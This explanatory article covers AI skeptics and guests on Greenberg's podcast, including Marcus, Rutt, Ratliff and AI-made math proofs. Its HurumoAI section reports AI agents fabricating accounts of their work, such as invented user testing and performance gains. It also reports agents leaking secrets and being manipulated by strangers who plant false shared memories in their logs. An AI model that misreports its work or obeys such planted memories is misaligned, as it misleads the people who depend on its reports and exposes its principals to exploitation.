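# Skeptics of AI Doom and AI Hype on the Clearer Thinking Podcast

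## The podcast, its host and two kinds of doubt about AI

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is a weekly interview podcast about psychology, philosophy, science and society that occasionally covers artificial intelligence. Greenberg is a mathematician and entrepreneur. Some of his AI guests fear that AI will be catastrophic for humanity. Others question that fear, or question what companies and enthusiasts claim AI can do. People who raise either kind of doubt tend to be called "AI skeptics," although they doubt quite different things.

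The oldest episode listed in MyPodcastData's *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is dated October 13, 2020. Muir (2021), in *Thought-provoking episodes from 6 months of our podcast*, counted almost 50 episodes by late May 2021 and said the show was six months old, so it may have launched publicly a few weeks after the October date. In Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), Greenberg recalled that Josh Castle, later the show's producer, prompted the show by asking whether he had thought of starting a podcast and then offering to edit it. By mid-May 2026, Play Podcasts' *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* listed 311 episodes, or roughly 410 hours of audio. Most run between 69 and 86 minutes.

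According to the Clearer Thinking website, each week's guest brings four important ideas to discuss. Greenberg questions the guest about them, and the team publishes a transcript. Early titles often pair two subjects ("Superintelligence and Consciousness"), while recent ones usually pose a single question, so how much of an episode concerns AI varies. *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023) lists three subjects, of which only the first is clearly about AI. Each episode also comes with a list of questions, which shows what came up but not how the guest answered.

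### The host

Greenberg came to podcasting from mathematics and finance. According to TIGER 21's *Spencer Greenberg*, he co-founded Rebellion Research, a quantitative hedge fund in New York, in 2005, at 22. He then earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at New York University with a dissertation called "Machine Learning at Extremes." Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Spencer Greenberg* dates the degree to 2016. Foresight Institute's *Spencer Greenberg* describes the work he is now best known for: ClearerThinking.org, which offers about 80 free tools for making decisions and improving one's life, and Spark Wave, which runs psychology research and builds products from it. He also wrote a self-help book, *The 12 Levers*, with Jeremy Stevenson, and discussed it in Reason's *How much control do you have over your mind?* (2026).

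Greenberg's knowledge of machine learning matters for the AI episodes because he does not have to take a guest's word for how these systems work, as he might with a chemist (he says he knows very little chemistry). He also has his own views about AI, so he is not a neutral moderator.

### Two doubts

The first kind of doubt is about "AI doom", the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. A person can reject this view because they think that such AI will never arrive, that people will keep it under control if it does, or that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to call it likely.

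The second doubt is about AI's abilities. "AI hype" means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. People who complain of hype are usually talking about existing products or a company's promises for the next year or two.

These doubts affect each other. If today's systems are weaker than advertised, dangerous ones may be further away, so people who doubt the hype often worry less about doom. But a person can doubt the hype and still worry. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the standard example. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk on The Good Fight, he argued that the industry has taken the wrong path with its dominant kind of model, and also that superior AI may seriously threaten humanity when it does come. A person can also believe AI will be very capable without expecting doom, because such a system threatens human survival only if people lose control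 of it or put it to terrible use.

Some critics hold both doubts for a connected reason. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff devoted a monologue on his podcast Team Human to the idea that technology executives' warnings about AI feel like a coordinated money grab. He titled the written version "AI Panic = AI Hype." On that account, a warning that AI might destroy the world also advertises the product's power, so anyone who discounts the advertisement should discount the warning too.

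Greenberg himself has little of either kind of doubt about AI. In *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI*, published in April 2026, he wrote that the technology had turned a corner and compared it to the splitting of the atom, which gave the world both abundant energy and nuclear weapons. The possible harms he lists range from scams and job loss to a threat to human civilization, and he thinks all of it is very uncertain.

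| | Doubts that AI threatens human survival | Takes the threat seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts what people claim for current AI** | Douglas Rushkoff, for whom the panic is a kind of hype | Gary Marcus, who thinks language models are the wrong path but fears what may come later |
| **Thinks current AI is very capable** | An optimist who expects powerful AI to stay under human control | Spencer Greenberg, with reservations about overclaiming |

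Greenberg calls AI both one of the most overhyped technologies and one of the most underhyped. He concedes that even the best systems make mistakes and that people often need to check their work, but he objects when people treat an exaggerated claim about AI as evidence that the technology is weak. He thinks they do this because they have tried only free or year-old versions, because they dislike AI and the companies behind it, or because they are reacting to real exaggeration elsewhere.

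This explains why some people underrate AI, but it does not answer critics who use the newest systems and can point to particular failures. To answer them, Greenberg relies on examples. He wrote that over about 18 months AI had gone from making simple mathematical mistakes to solving research problems that a few serious mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. He had also tried to make a working web game in under twelve hours without writing any code, and to his surprise he succeeded. A hobby game is modest evidence about professional software, but it is better evidence against the claim he was disputing, that the tools are useless.

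A few terms recur on both sides of the argument. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A hallucination is a false statement that an LLM presents as fact. Scaling means improving AI with more data, more computing power and larger models. One rival approach, neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks (the kind of learning system that underlies LLMs) with explicit rules, databases or programs. An AI agent takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, while a plain chatbot only replies.

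Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Speakers define AGI differently, so two who seem to disagree about how soon it will come may be using different definitions. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Much of the dispute over doom is about whether anyone will manage this in time.

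### Who comes on to talk about AI

The guests who worried about AI came early. Muir records that within months of the launch, Greenberg had talked with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and with Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, about why AGI might be inherently dangerous. Later episodes gave more room to doubt, or at least to closer examination. On June 1, 2023, Jim Rutt discussed what language models are doing when they produce text. Adam Russell appeared in Clearer Thinking's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024), an August 2 episode about whether there is a middle ground between the two. The journalist Evan Ratliff described working alongside AI agents in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), dated February 28.

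By a rough count, AI is a main subject of nine of the 62 episodes that appeared between February 26, 2025 and June 5, 2026, or about one in seven. The count leaves out two episodes from October 2025. The listings come from Play Podcasts up to early May 2025, Podurama's *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* from then to October 1, and Metacast's *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* from October 22 onward. In one of the nine episodes, Greenberg faces an AI clone of himself instead of an outside guest.

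Of the other eight guests, five are publicly known for warning about where AI is heading:

- Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture (July 2025)
- Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (July 2025)
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on "the most important century" (August 2025)
- Kristian Rönn, on the AI arms race (September 2025)
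- Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on an international agreement to restrain dangerous AI (May 2026)

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discussed policy and US-China relations, and the economist Anton Korinek discussed jobs and growth. Ratliff was the only guest whose subject was partly AI's shortcomings. No episode title in the period indicates a case against AI doom. By this count, worried guests outnumber skeptics by about five to one. The guests are sorted by episode title and reputation, and the numbers are small, but worried guests would still outnumber skeptics even if there were two more skeptics in the October gap.

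The audience may be part of the reason. In Clearer Thinking's 200th episode, Greenberg said that many listeners who answered a survey identified as rationalists or effective altruists, two overlapping movements in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. He also said that he chooses guests who have ideas worth discussing and can explain them well. The ideas don't have to be correct, so an invitation doesn't imply that he agrees with the guest. He turns away people he believes are evil, though he thinks there are far fewer of them than most people suppose.

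### How Greenberg disagrees

Greenberg is friendly to guests even when he doubts their claims. In Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022), Uri Bram, who works on the show, hosted and asked Greenberg how he could be both agreeable and skeptical. Greenberg put himself at about the 78th percentile for the personality trait of agreeableness and said he wants people to feel good while they talk to him. He also said he is "extremely skeptical" of what people tell him. When he doesn't believe a guest's claim, he tries to become curious about it and asks how the person came to think so. If he has a counterargument, he asks the guest to respond to it: "What would you say to the argument that...?" He said the aim is "exploring the truth together," with enough of the reasoning in the open for listeners to judge.

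Bram tested this by asking whether Greenberg would tell him flatly that he was wrong if he announced mid-conversation that left-handed people are bad at math. Greenberg answered that he would be intrigued, say he was surprised and ask what made Bram think so. But if a guest simply misremembers a number, he and the guest usually stop, look it up and record that part again. Some errors therefore never reach the transcript, and the disagreements that remain tend to be ones that nobody can settle by looking something up.

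Greenberg admits that the approach has a drawback. Listeners had complained in a survey that he didn't challenge guests enough, and he said he was working on it. Two years later, in the 200th episode, he talked about moments when a conversation can either stay comfortable or become more honest. He had been nodding along at a party while a woman described her astrology practice, then stopped and asked whether she would want to know if astrology didn't work. She said she would, and they discussed how one could find out. He thinks the trick is to challenge the claim without questioning the person's integrity. He also tries to bring guests back to the point their case depends on, even when they have made nine others since. That may be the more useful habit with guests who have well-rehearsed public positions, as most people who argue about AI for a living do.

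By 2025 Greenberg was applying the same discipline to himself. For Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025), released on July 11, the team collected criticisms of him in a spreadsheet and Castle chose the most interesting. Greenberg had to steel-man each one (state it in its strongest form) before saying what he thought. One listener objected to his view that AI companies should watermark the text their models write, suggesting that the companies might not have done so because nobody can make it work reliably.

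Greenberg's steel-man of the case against watermarking was that people will build tools to strip the watermark out, that a second AI could reword the text, and that cheats will move to other companies if only some adopt the scheme. He accepted all of these points and still disagreed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. In the scheme he described, the software makes roughly half the vocabulary slightly more likely at each step and the other half slightly less likely, with a different split every time. The text reads like ordinary prose, but the company can reconstruct the splits afterward and count how many tokens came from the favored half.

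Castle asked whether a three-word answer would be much harder to identify than three paragraphs, and Greenberg agreed at once. Words in ordinary text should land in the favored half about 50 percent of the time. Suppose the watermark raises that to 70 percent. Over 200 words, watermarked text would have about 140 hits against 100 for ordinary text, a difference that would almost never happen by chance. But with only three words, all three would land in the favored half in one of every eight ordinary texts.

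Greenberg answered that a barrier against evasion doesn't have to be perfect. He said many students who would paste in an essay at no risk will hesitate if they might get caught, provided all the big developers take part, and he named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Even then, anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step.

The steel-man also didn't quite address the listener's question, which was whether watermarking works at all. Greenberg mostly defended a different point, that people can get around it. His evidence that it works was partly the mechanism, which is sound enough, and partly the word of an unnamed person who had told him that at least one company already had a working version.

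## Gary Marcus on the limits of large language models

Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models like those behind ChatGPT are the wrong foundation for general intelligence. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, according to Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Metacast and the other episode listings show no interview with him on Greenberg's podcast between June 2024 and early June 2026 (apart from the October 2025 gap), so this section takes his case from his own writing and from interviews with other hosts.

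### Why text prediction might not be enough

In a conversation at the World Science Festival, Marcus said that language models "build an approximation of how people use words." A model can do that without keeping a stable record of facts that someone could inspect or correct.

Suppose somebody asks when Uber bought Geometric Intelligence. A database of company sales has a row for the deal, with columns for the buyer, the company and the year. The software finds the row and returns 2016. If there is no such row, it returns nothing. If a clerk typed the wrong year, correcting that one cell makes every later answer right.

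A language model working from memory continues the sentence "Uber bought Geometric Intelligence in" by giving every possible next token a probability, rather than by looking up a record. In an invented example, 2016, the correct year, might get 60 percent, 2017 might get 20, 2015 might get 15, and everything else would share the remaining 5. If the software picks tokens in those proportions, it will be wrong 40 percent of the time, in the same assured tone as when it is right. If the question is about a sale that never happened, the probabilities still add up to 100 percent. The training text probably contained thousands of sentences about technology companies buying each other, so some recent year will look likely, and the model may well print it. Because the same process produces both true and false answers, Marcus sees hallucination as a consequence of the design and doesn't expect developers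 to patch it away.

The example slightly understates what current products can do. Developers train models to answer "I don't know", and many chatbots can search the web before they answer. But a chatbot that searches relies on a record outside the model, which is close to what Marcus recommends.

He explains failures on unfamiliar problems in a similar way. The model approximates what people have written, so it does well on kinds of problems they have written a lot about but has less to draw on for others. A calculator, by contrast, can multiply two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, because its rule works for any digits.

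Marcus grants that more data and larger models should make such gaps rarer. He told the World Science Festival audience that improvement with more data was always to be expected, but that it was equally obvious this wouldn't be enough for AGI. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Hoffmann interviewed him about why he thinks language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns." In February 2025, Marcus wrote a Fortune commentary whose title called the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI the most underreported and important story in AI.

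People in the AI industry have since moved somewhat toward Marcus's view of scaling. In the December 2024 Clearer Thinking episode *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)*, Greenberg asked Patel, a podcaster, what he had learned from interviewing the heads of AI companies. Patel said they differed in how much they believed in scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic seemed to think they could reach AGI fairly soon by making their current systems bigger, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not seem to think so. In November 2025, Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* published an interview with Sutskever titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research," which included the remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people."

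Pure scaling has become hard to test because developers no longer rely on it alone. They also train models by trial and error on tasks whose results software can check, and they connect the models to search engines and other programs. If such a system succeeds, Marcus can credit whatever the developers added. He may be right each time, but then his claim about pure scaling is little help in predicting what AI companies will manage to build.

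### The neurosymbolic alternative

Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network works with symbolic software such as a database. In the Uber example, the language model would turn the question into a database query, the database would return 2016 or nothing, and the model would put the result into a sentence. The model might still look up the wrong company or misreport the result, but a person could compare the query, the record and the answer to find the error.

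Symbolic systems need somebody to write down the facts and rules, which is manageable for company sales but very hard for common sense. This old weakness is one reason AI researchers turned to systems that learn from data. A hybrid is supposed to get flexibility from its neural part and exactness from its symbolic part, but how much it gains depends on how much of a problem people can state explicitly.

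By August 2026, Marcus could point to products that already combined language models with traditional symbolic systems. In The American Prospect's *An AI Expert Explains the Hype* (2026), he and the hosts discussed how chatbots had improved as developers combined the two, and how the technology still felt "stuck in the mud."

### Why he still wants regulation

Marcus thinks AI is overrated but still sees a need to regulate it, because unreliable systems do harm when people trust them too much. unSILOed Podcast's *Challenging AI’s Capabilities with Gary Marcus* covers what he calls the "gullibility gap," people's tendency to overestimate what AI can do, along with misinformation, discrimination and the case for an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA requires drug companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. An equivalent for AI would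 put the burden of proof on developers, whereas now outsiders often discover problems after release.

Marcus has publicly argued for oversight since at least 2023, when he testified alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman at a Senate hearing. In May 2026 he, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques wrote in Fortune that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus told an interviewer that companies' self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Trump held that the country must not lose its lead over China.

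Marcus's fear of later AI, which he discussed on The Good Fight, is compatible with his view that large language models have limits. Those limits will no longer protect anyone if researchers find a better method, perhaps the hybrid he recommends. His technical advice could bring the danger closer if it works, which gives him a reason to want the rules in place first.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

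On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, announced "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

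This disproves any claim that systems built on language models cannot solve new, hard problems. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for more than 150 years, and there was no published proof for a model to imitate.

Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, so AI hadn't done it alone and AGI hadn't arrived. Alpöge and Claude had also depended on Lean and on mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

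Software that checks each step of a proof can make a model far more reliable. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance that the whole proof is right without checking is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the software tests every step and the model retries after each failure with the same odds, it needs only about 1,010 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish a correct proof. Real mistakes are less regular than this, and some steps are far harder than others. Still, checking makes a fairly reliable model extremely reliable when wrong answers only waste time, but a doctor choosing a treatment has no program that can instantly reject the wrong one.

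Marcus's reply defends his claims that text prediction alone, without tools, isn't enough and that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can easily check an answer. It is a much weaker defense of the idea that language models are a dead end. Lean can reject a bad step and automate some routine ones, but it doesn't come up with a strategy for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had Lean and mathlib for years without proving it. Claude and Alpöge supplied what was missing, and a neural network joined to a symbolic checker looks a lot like the hybrid Marcus has been asking for.

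His point about human guidance is also weaker than it looks. Alpöge said he steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them with hardly any steering. The results still needed checking, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

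Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that didn't generalize to much else. But Deep Blue was built to play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming and ordinary writing. The analogy fits Lean and mathlib better than it fits Claude.

He also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had yet to yield any new technique. Alpöge had given that page count as a joke, and admitted the day after Marcus's post that the real figure was about 60,000, which is still too long for anyone to read. Landymore contrasts the proof with another mathematician's human-written attempt of under 1,000 pages, and notes that many mathematicians doubt the value of proofs they can't understand. They have a fair complaint about how much the proof teaches, but it has no bearing on whether the system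 solved the problem. Marcus's remark that the news hardly moved Anthropic's share price has no bearing on that either, because investors care about profits, and a proof in pure mathematics doesn't bring in many customers.

### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

Patel used to share part of Marcus's doubt. In his June 2025 essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner," he described continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, as a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this approach would be doomed if AI were really close to learning as people do. He described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term.

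When he talked to Greenberg in December 2024, he was undecided about where AI would lead. He thought a lot depended on whether AGI could quickly lead to something as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. If it couldn't, he said, there was more reason to be a little skeptical of the doomers and to take fewer precautions.

Greenberg didn't think the answer would change much. Even if AI levels off at doing nearly any task about as well as 99 percent of people, he argued, a million copies of one system could still coordinate better than human colleagues. They might also run at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, fast enough to do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Patel basically agreed, but because people have spent thousands of years learning to run larger organizations, he expected companies staffed entirely by AI to take at least many years to become efficient. After that,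 he thought they would outcompete human firms, because an owner could copy the best workers along with everything they knew.

On November 13, 2026, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development," Patel said he had shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

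Marcus and Patel therefore disagree about how far the lesson of mathematics applies to other fields. AI research probably falls between mathematics and medicine. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't as easily judge which question is worth a month of expensive experiments. If the measurable part is most of the job, Patel's forecast could still be correct even if Marcus is right that medicine and business will lag.

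The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in "AI researchers debate what we should do next," a debate Patel published on November 27. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation and matching the best experts are different milestones, so the two forecasts are not simply ten years apart.

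## Jim Rutt and Evan Ratliff on what language models and AI agents can do

Jim Rutt and Evan Ratliff both accepted much of what enthusiasts say about AI when they appeared on Greenberg's podcast. In June 2023, Rutt, a podcast host and former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center, thought LLMs would probably be the biggest technology since the personal computer. He doubted that they were sentient or that making them larger would be enough. Ratliff, who appeared in February 2026, had set up a small company staffed by AI agents. He was impressed by the software they wrote but much less impressed by them as colleagues. He said he was "not really pro or anti" but "always skeptical."

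### Rutt on word prediction and scale

Rutt described a language model on Clearer Thinking as a predictor of words, the same basic description Marcus gives. He said the predictions come from correlations that software finds in a huge body of text, between words both near each other and far apart, and "that's really all an LLM is."

Rutt asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to name the ten most prominent guests on his own show, and about five of the people it listed had never been on it. Greenberg tried the same question about his podcast and also got five real guests and five false ones, including a couple of people he had been planning to invite. Rutt found GPT-3.5 as good as a history book on George Washington, about whom people have written a great deal. The newer GPT-4 usually got nine of Rutt's ten guests right.

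Rutt flatly denied that the models were sentient. He thought people read too much into them because, until then, only humans had used language. He said the models were simple feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without circling back. He also said they had no logic, almost no internal loops and no way of changing themselves.

That is a fair description of how a model produces one token, but each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the whole process does loop. Developers have since extended this looping, and by 2026 Greenberg was describing research tools that worked for 20 or 30 minutes before they answered. This weakens an argument against sentience based on missing loops, though it doesn't show that a model is sentient. Greenberg was less certain than Rutt. He told Ratliff that nobody knows how to distinguish real experience from a performance of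 it, and that asking the model doesn't help because it answers the way its character is supposed to. Ratliff thought it "a bit ridiculous" to worry much about consciousness in current models.

Rutt thought most of the improvement between GPT versions came from size, though he didn't know what OpenAI had done to reduce hallucinations in GPT-4. He estimated that each recent version had taken about eight times the resources of the one before and was two to two and a half times as capable. If those guesses were right, a tenfold improvement would take between about 190 and 1,000 times the resources, although capability has no agreed unit. He also suspected that there was a limit to what any model of word correlations could do.

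This is close to Marcus's view of scaling, but Rutt was far more optimistic. He expected programmers to surround the language model with memory, symbolic AI and other software, and thought the result could be spectacular even if LLMs never got better than GPT-4. He demonstrated a small version during the conversation. He typed a short hint about a love affair that ends in murder, and his program had GPT-3.5 expand it into a synopsis. The program then had the model divide the synopsis into 16 scenes. A screenwriter would eventually be able to edit the text at every stage. Greenberg said this was like going from one AI assistant to a swarm of them.

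Rutt guessed that GPT-4 could write a 300-line program reasonably well. AI had long since passed that limit by the time Greenberg interviewed Ratliff. The day before that interview, Greenberg told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a system that reads each incoming email and guesses what role the sender plays in his life. He did this in between other work and never looked at the code, but the system worked.

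Greenberg's 2023 account of when ChatGPT was useful to him has held up better than the figures. He found it most useful when he could quickly verify its answer, or when it didn't matter if the answer was wrong 10 percent of the time.

### How worried Rutt was

Rutt listed six risks, beginning with one he named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will destroy humanity. In that scenario, an AI slightly smarter than any human designs a smarter successor, which designs another, until one of them takes over the world, perhaps within hours. Rutt thought this possible but saw "zero risk of that coming from the LLM directly." He believed most people expected that kind of AI in about 20 years, and he wanted the US government to fund research on the danger. Greenberg replied that 20 years is not very long.

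The word "directly" limits Rutt's reassurance to LLMs on their own, but he expected the most impressive systems to combine LLMs with other software.

The other risks he described were slower. Governments and advertisers could misuse existing AI. AI could speed up an economy that he thought was already destroying the biosphere. People could hand over so many decisions that they lost the ability to make them, or become more and more detached from reality. He was least worried about computers gradually taking over the land that living things need.

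Greenberg proposed two additions to Rutt's list. He worried that people might lose control of society to competing AI systems, as well as losing their skills. Rutt thought the list implied this but conceded that he hadn't focused on it. Greenberg also raised the possibility that one company would do most of the world's intellectual work. Rutt at first saw no reason for a single winner, but then he thought of a firm that learned to produce films and books better than anyone else, and he added this possibility to the list as number seven.

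They disagreed more about models that anyone can download. Greenberg observed that a company can monitor people who use its model over the internet and cut off those who abuse it, but not once they have their own copy. Rutt wasn't very worried, mainly because he thought nobody could stop such models from spreading. Even if he is right that restrictions would fail, the misuse would be no less harmful.

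### Ratliff's company

Ratliff makes *Shell Game*, a podcast in which he tries AI on himself and the people around him. For its second season he founded HurumoAI, where everyone except him was to be an AI agent. He told Clearer Thinking that he began building it in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. They combined several existing products so that each agent had its own memory and could use email, phone, text and the workplace chat program Slack.

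*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists the five agents' jobs: Kyle was co-chief executive with Ratliff, Megan ran sales and marketing, Ash ran technology and product, Jennifer headed human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate. Ratliff asked them to run the business day to day and build an app.

The agents also had to manage a human intern, Julia, who knew from the start that her supervisors were AI. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff said this went poorly. An agent would give her a task and later have no record of it, which made it impossible to check her work. According to Rock-Torcivia, Jennifer once sent her 11 Slack messages in a minute asking how things were going, and Megan fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. But Julia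 also saw an advantage in AI colleagues: she worried less about being judged and found it easier to bring up ideas with them than with humans.

### Agents that won't start and agents that won't stop

Ratliff and Bohacek had half expected the agents to build the company on their own, perhaps within a week. Instead, the agents did nothing until something triggered them. A language model produces output only when software sends it input, so Ratliff had to set up calendar alerts, emails and Slack messages to trigger the agents.

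Stopping them was harder because one agent's message would trigger another's. If Ratliff asked about the weekend, an agent would describe a hike it had supposedly taken near San Francisco, another would praise the trail, and the exchange would continue until the account ran out of credits. Rock-Torcivia reports that when Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours. The exchange had cost $30 by the time he shut them down.

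Messages multiply quickly if all five agents share a channel and answer every message that somebody else posts. Ratliff's joke would bring five replies. Each reply would trigger the other four agents, producing 20 more messages, and then 80. The real agents evidently didn't answer everything, but they had no signal that the conversation was over. Ratliff's remedy was to tell them to contribute only once or twice to a given conversation. With a limit of two messages per agent, the offsite discussion would have ended after ten messages at most.

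The problem also occurs outside homemade systems. Greenberg once pressed a button to reserve a table at a Thai restaurant and discovered that he had sent an AI agent to phone it. The agent kept calling for two days, and he couldn't work out how to turn it off.

### How Kyle went to Stanford

Kyle's memory was a Google document that recorded every event since Ratliff created the agent. Ratliff thought it ran to about 300 pages by the time of the interview. Much of what it contained had never happened, including the education it listed for Kyle.

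In his original prompt, Ratliff wrote little more than that Kyle was a start-up type thinking about founding a company. When he phoned the agent and asked it to tell him more about itself, it had no biography to draw on, and a founder is unlikely to say "I don't have one." Training may have made that answer even less likely. Greenberg pointed out that developers ask people to rate a model's answers, and that raters who can't spot an error will tend to prefer a convincing answer to "I don't know." So the model produced a typical founder's history, with a Stanford degree and two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology.

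In an ordinary chatbot, this kind of hallucination, which Marcus describes, might have ended with the conversation. But Ratliff's software copied the call into the memory document. The next time somebody talked to Kyle, the software gave the model material from that document, including the claim that Kyle had gone to Stanford, and the model naturally repeated it. The software recorded the repetition too, so the document contained more support for the story each time it came up.

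The log didn't distinguish what had happened from what an agent had merely said. This was a bigger problem when the agents reported on their work. One told Ratliff that the company had done user testing with 200 people, which was entirely false. Rock-Torcivia describes a detailed report in which Ash said mobile performance was up 40 percent, though nobody had done any development. Ratliff guessed that the agents made up about 10 percent of what they told him.

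In 2023, Greenberg had been willing to accept this 10 percent error rate, but only for uses where mistakes didn't matter. Ratliff couldn't tell which 10 percent was false, so he had to check everything important.

### Helpful to everyone

Ratliff had to tell his agents not to give away company secrets, because otherwise they would do so when a stranger asked. Also, if someone emailed an idea for the product and the agents had the means to build it, they started building it without judging whether it was any good.

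Greenberg suggested that the model still did what people asked because its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant before Ratliff's prompt gave it the role of an executive. Ratliff agreed: "They're all AI assistants."

A stranger could also exploit the memory. Ratliff found it very hard to stop people from pretending they already knew an agent. If someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, the agent would reply with its own made-up recollections, and the exchange would go into the log. Kyle then had a written record of a friendship that never existed, which the stranger could use to ask for more. Greenberg called this a huge security vulnerability for any company that gave such agents important work.

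### What the trial can show

The agents did some things well. Given one request, Kyle could find hundreds of investors interested in AI, put their details in a spreadsheet and send each a tailored email in about 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, but Ratliff thought a human assistant would have made the same mistakes. The agents also built a working app, Sloth Surf, and had a prototype within three months. Users who feel like wasting time online can have an agent do it for them and email them a summary. Ratliff wrote none of the code, and he told Greenberg that thousands of people used the app. As of May 2026, the company had raised no money.

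One trial like this shows that certain failures happen, and it is evidence against the claim that anyone could buy a set of agents in 2025 and leave them to run a business. It can't show how often the failures occur, because Ratliff's 10 percent is an impression and he had no comparable company with human staff. Many human start-ups also fail to raise money. Ratliff kept changing models during the experiment, and he was making a show meant to entertain, where a disastrous meeting is more useful than a productive one.

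Ratliff also warned Greenberg not to draw conclusions from published AI experiments without seeing the full prompt, since a few words can change how a model behaves. Some listeners found Kyle obnoxious, for example, but Ratliff had told the model to play a start-up founder.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A few months later, a much larger team of agents succeeded at a far harder task, producing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic released the computer-checked version in September 2026, written in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that dozens of agents and one researcher took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

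Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. Turning such an argument into Lean still means filling in everything a human author would skip, and mathematicians had expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the researcher's guidance as occasional high-level instructions, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

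The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, a problem Ratliff would recognize. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that splits a theorem into small pieces and records which depend on which, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). An agent could use this record to find a piece that was ready to prove. Kyle had only a diary in date order, and Ratliff thought an organized database would have served it better.

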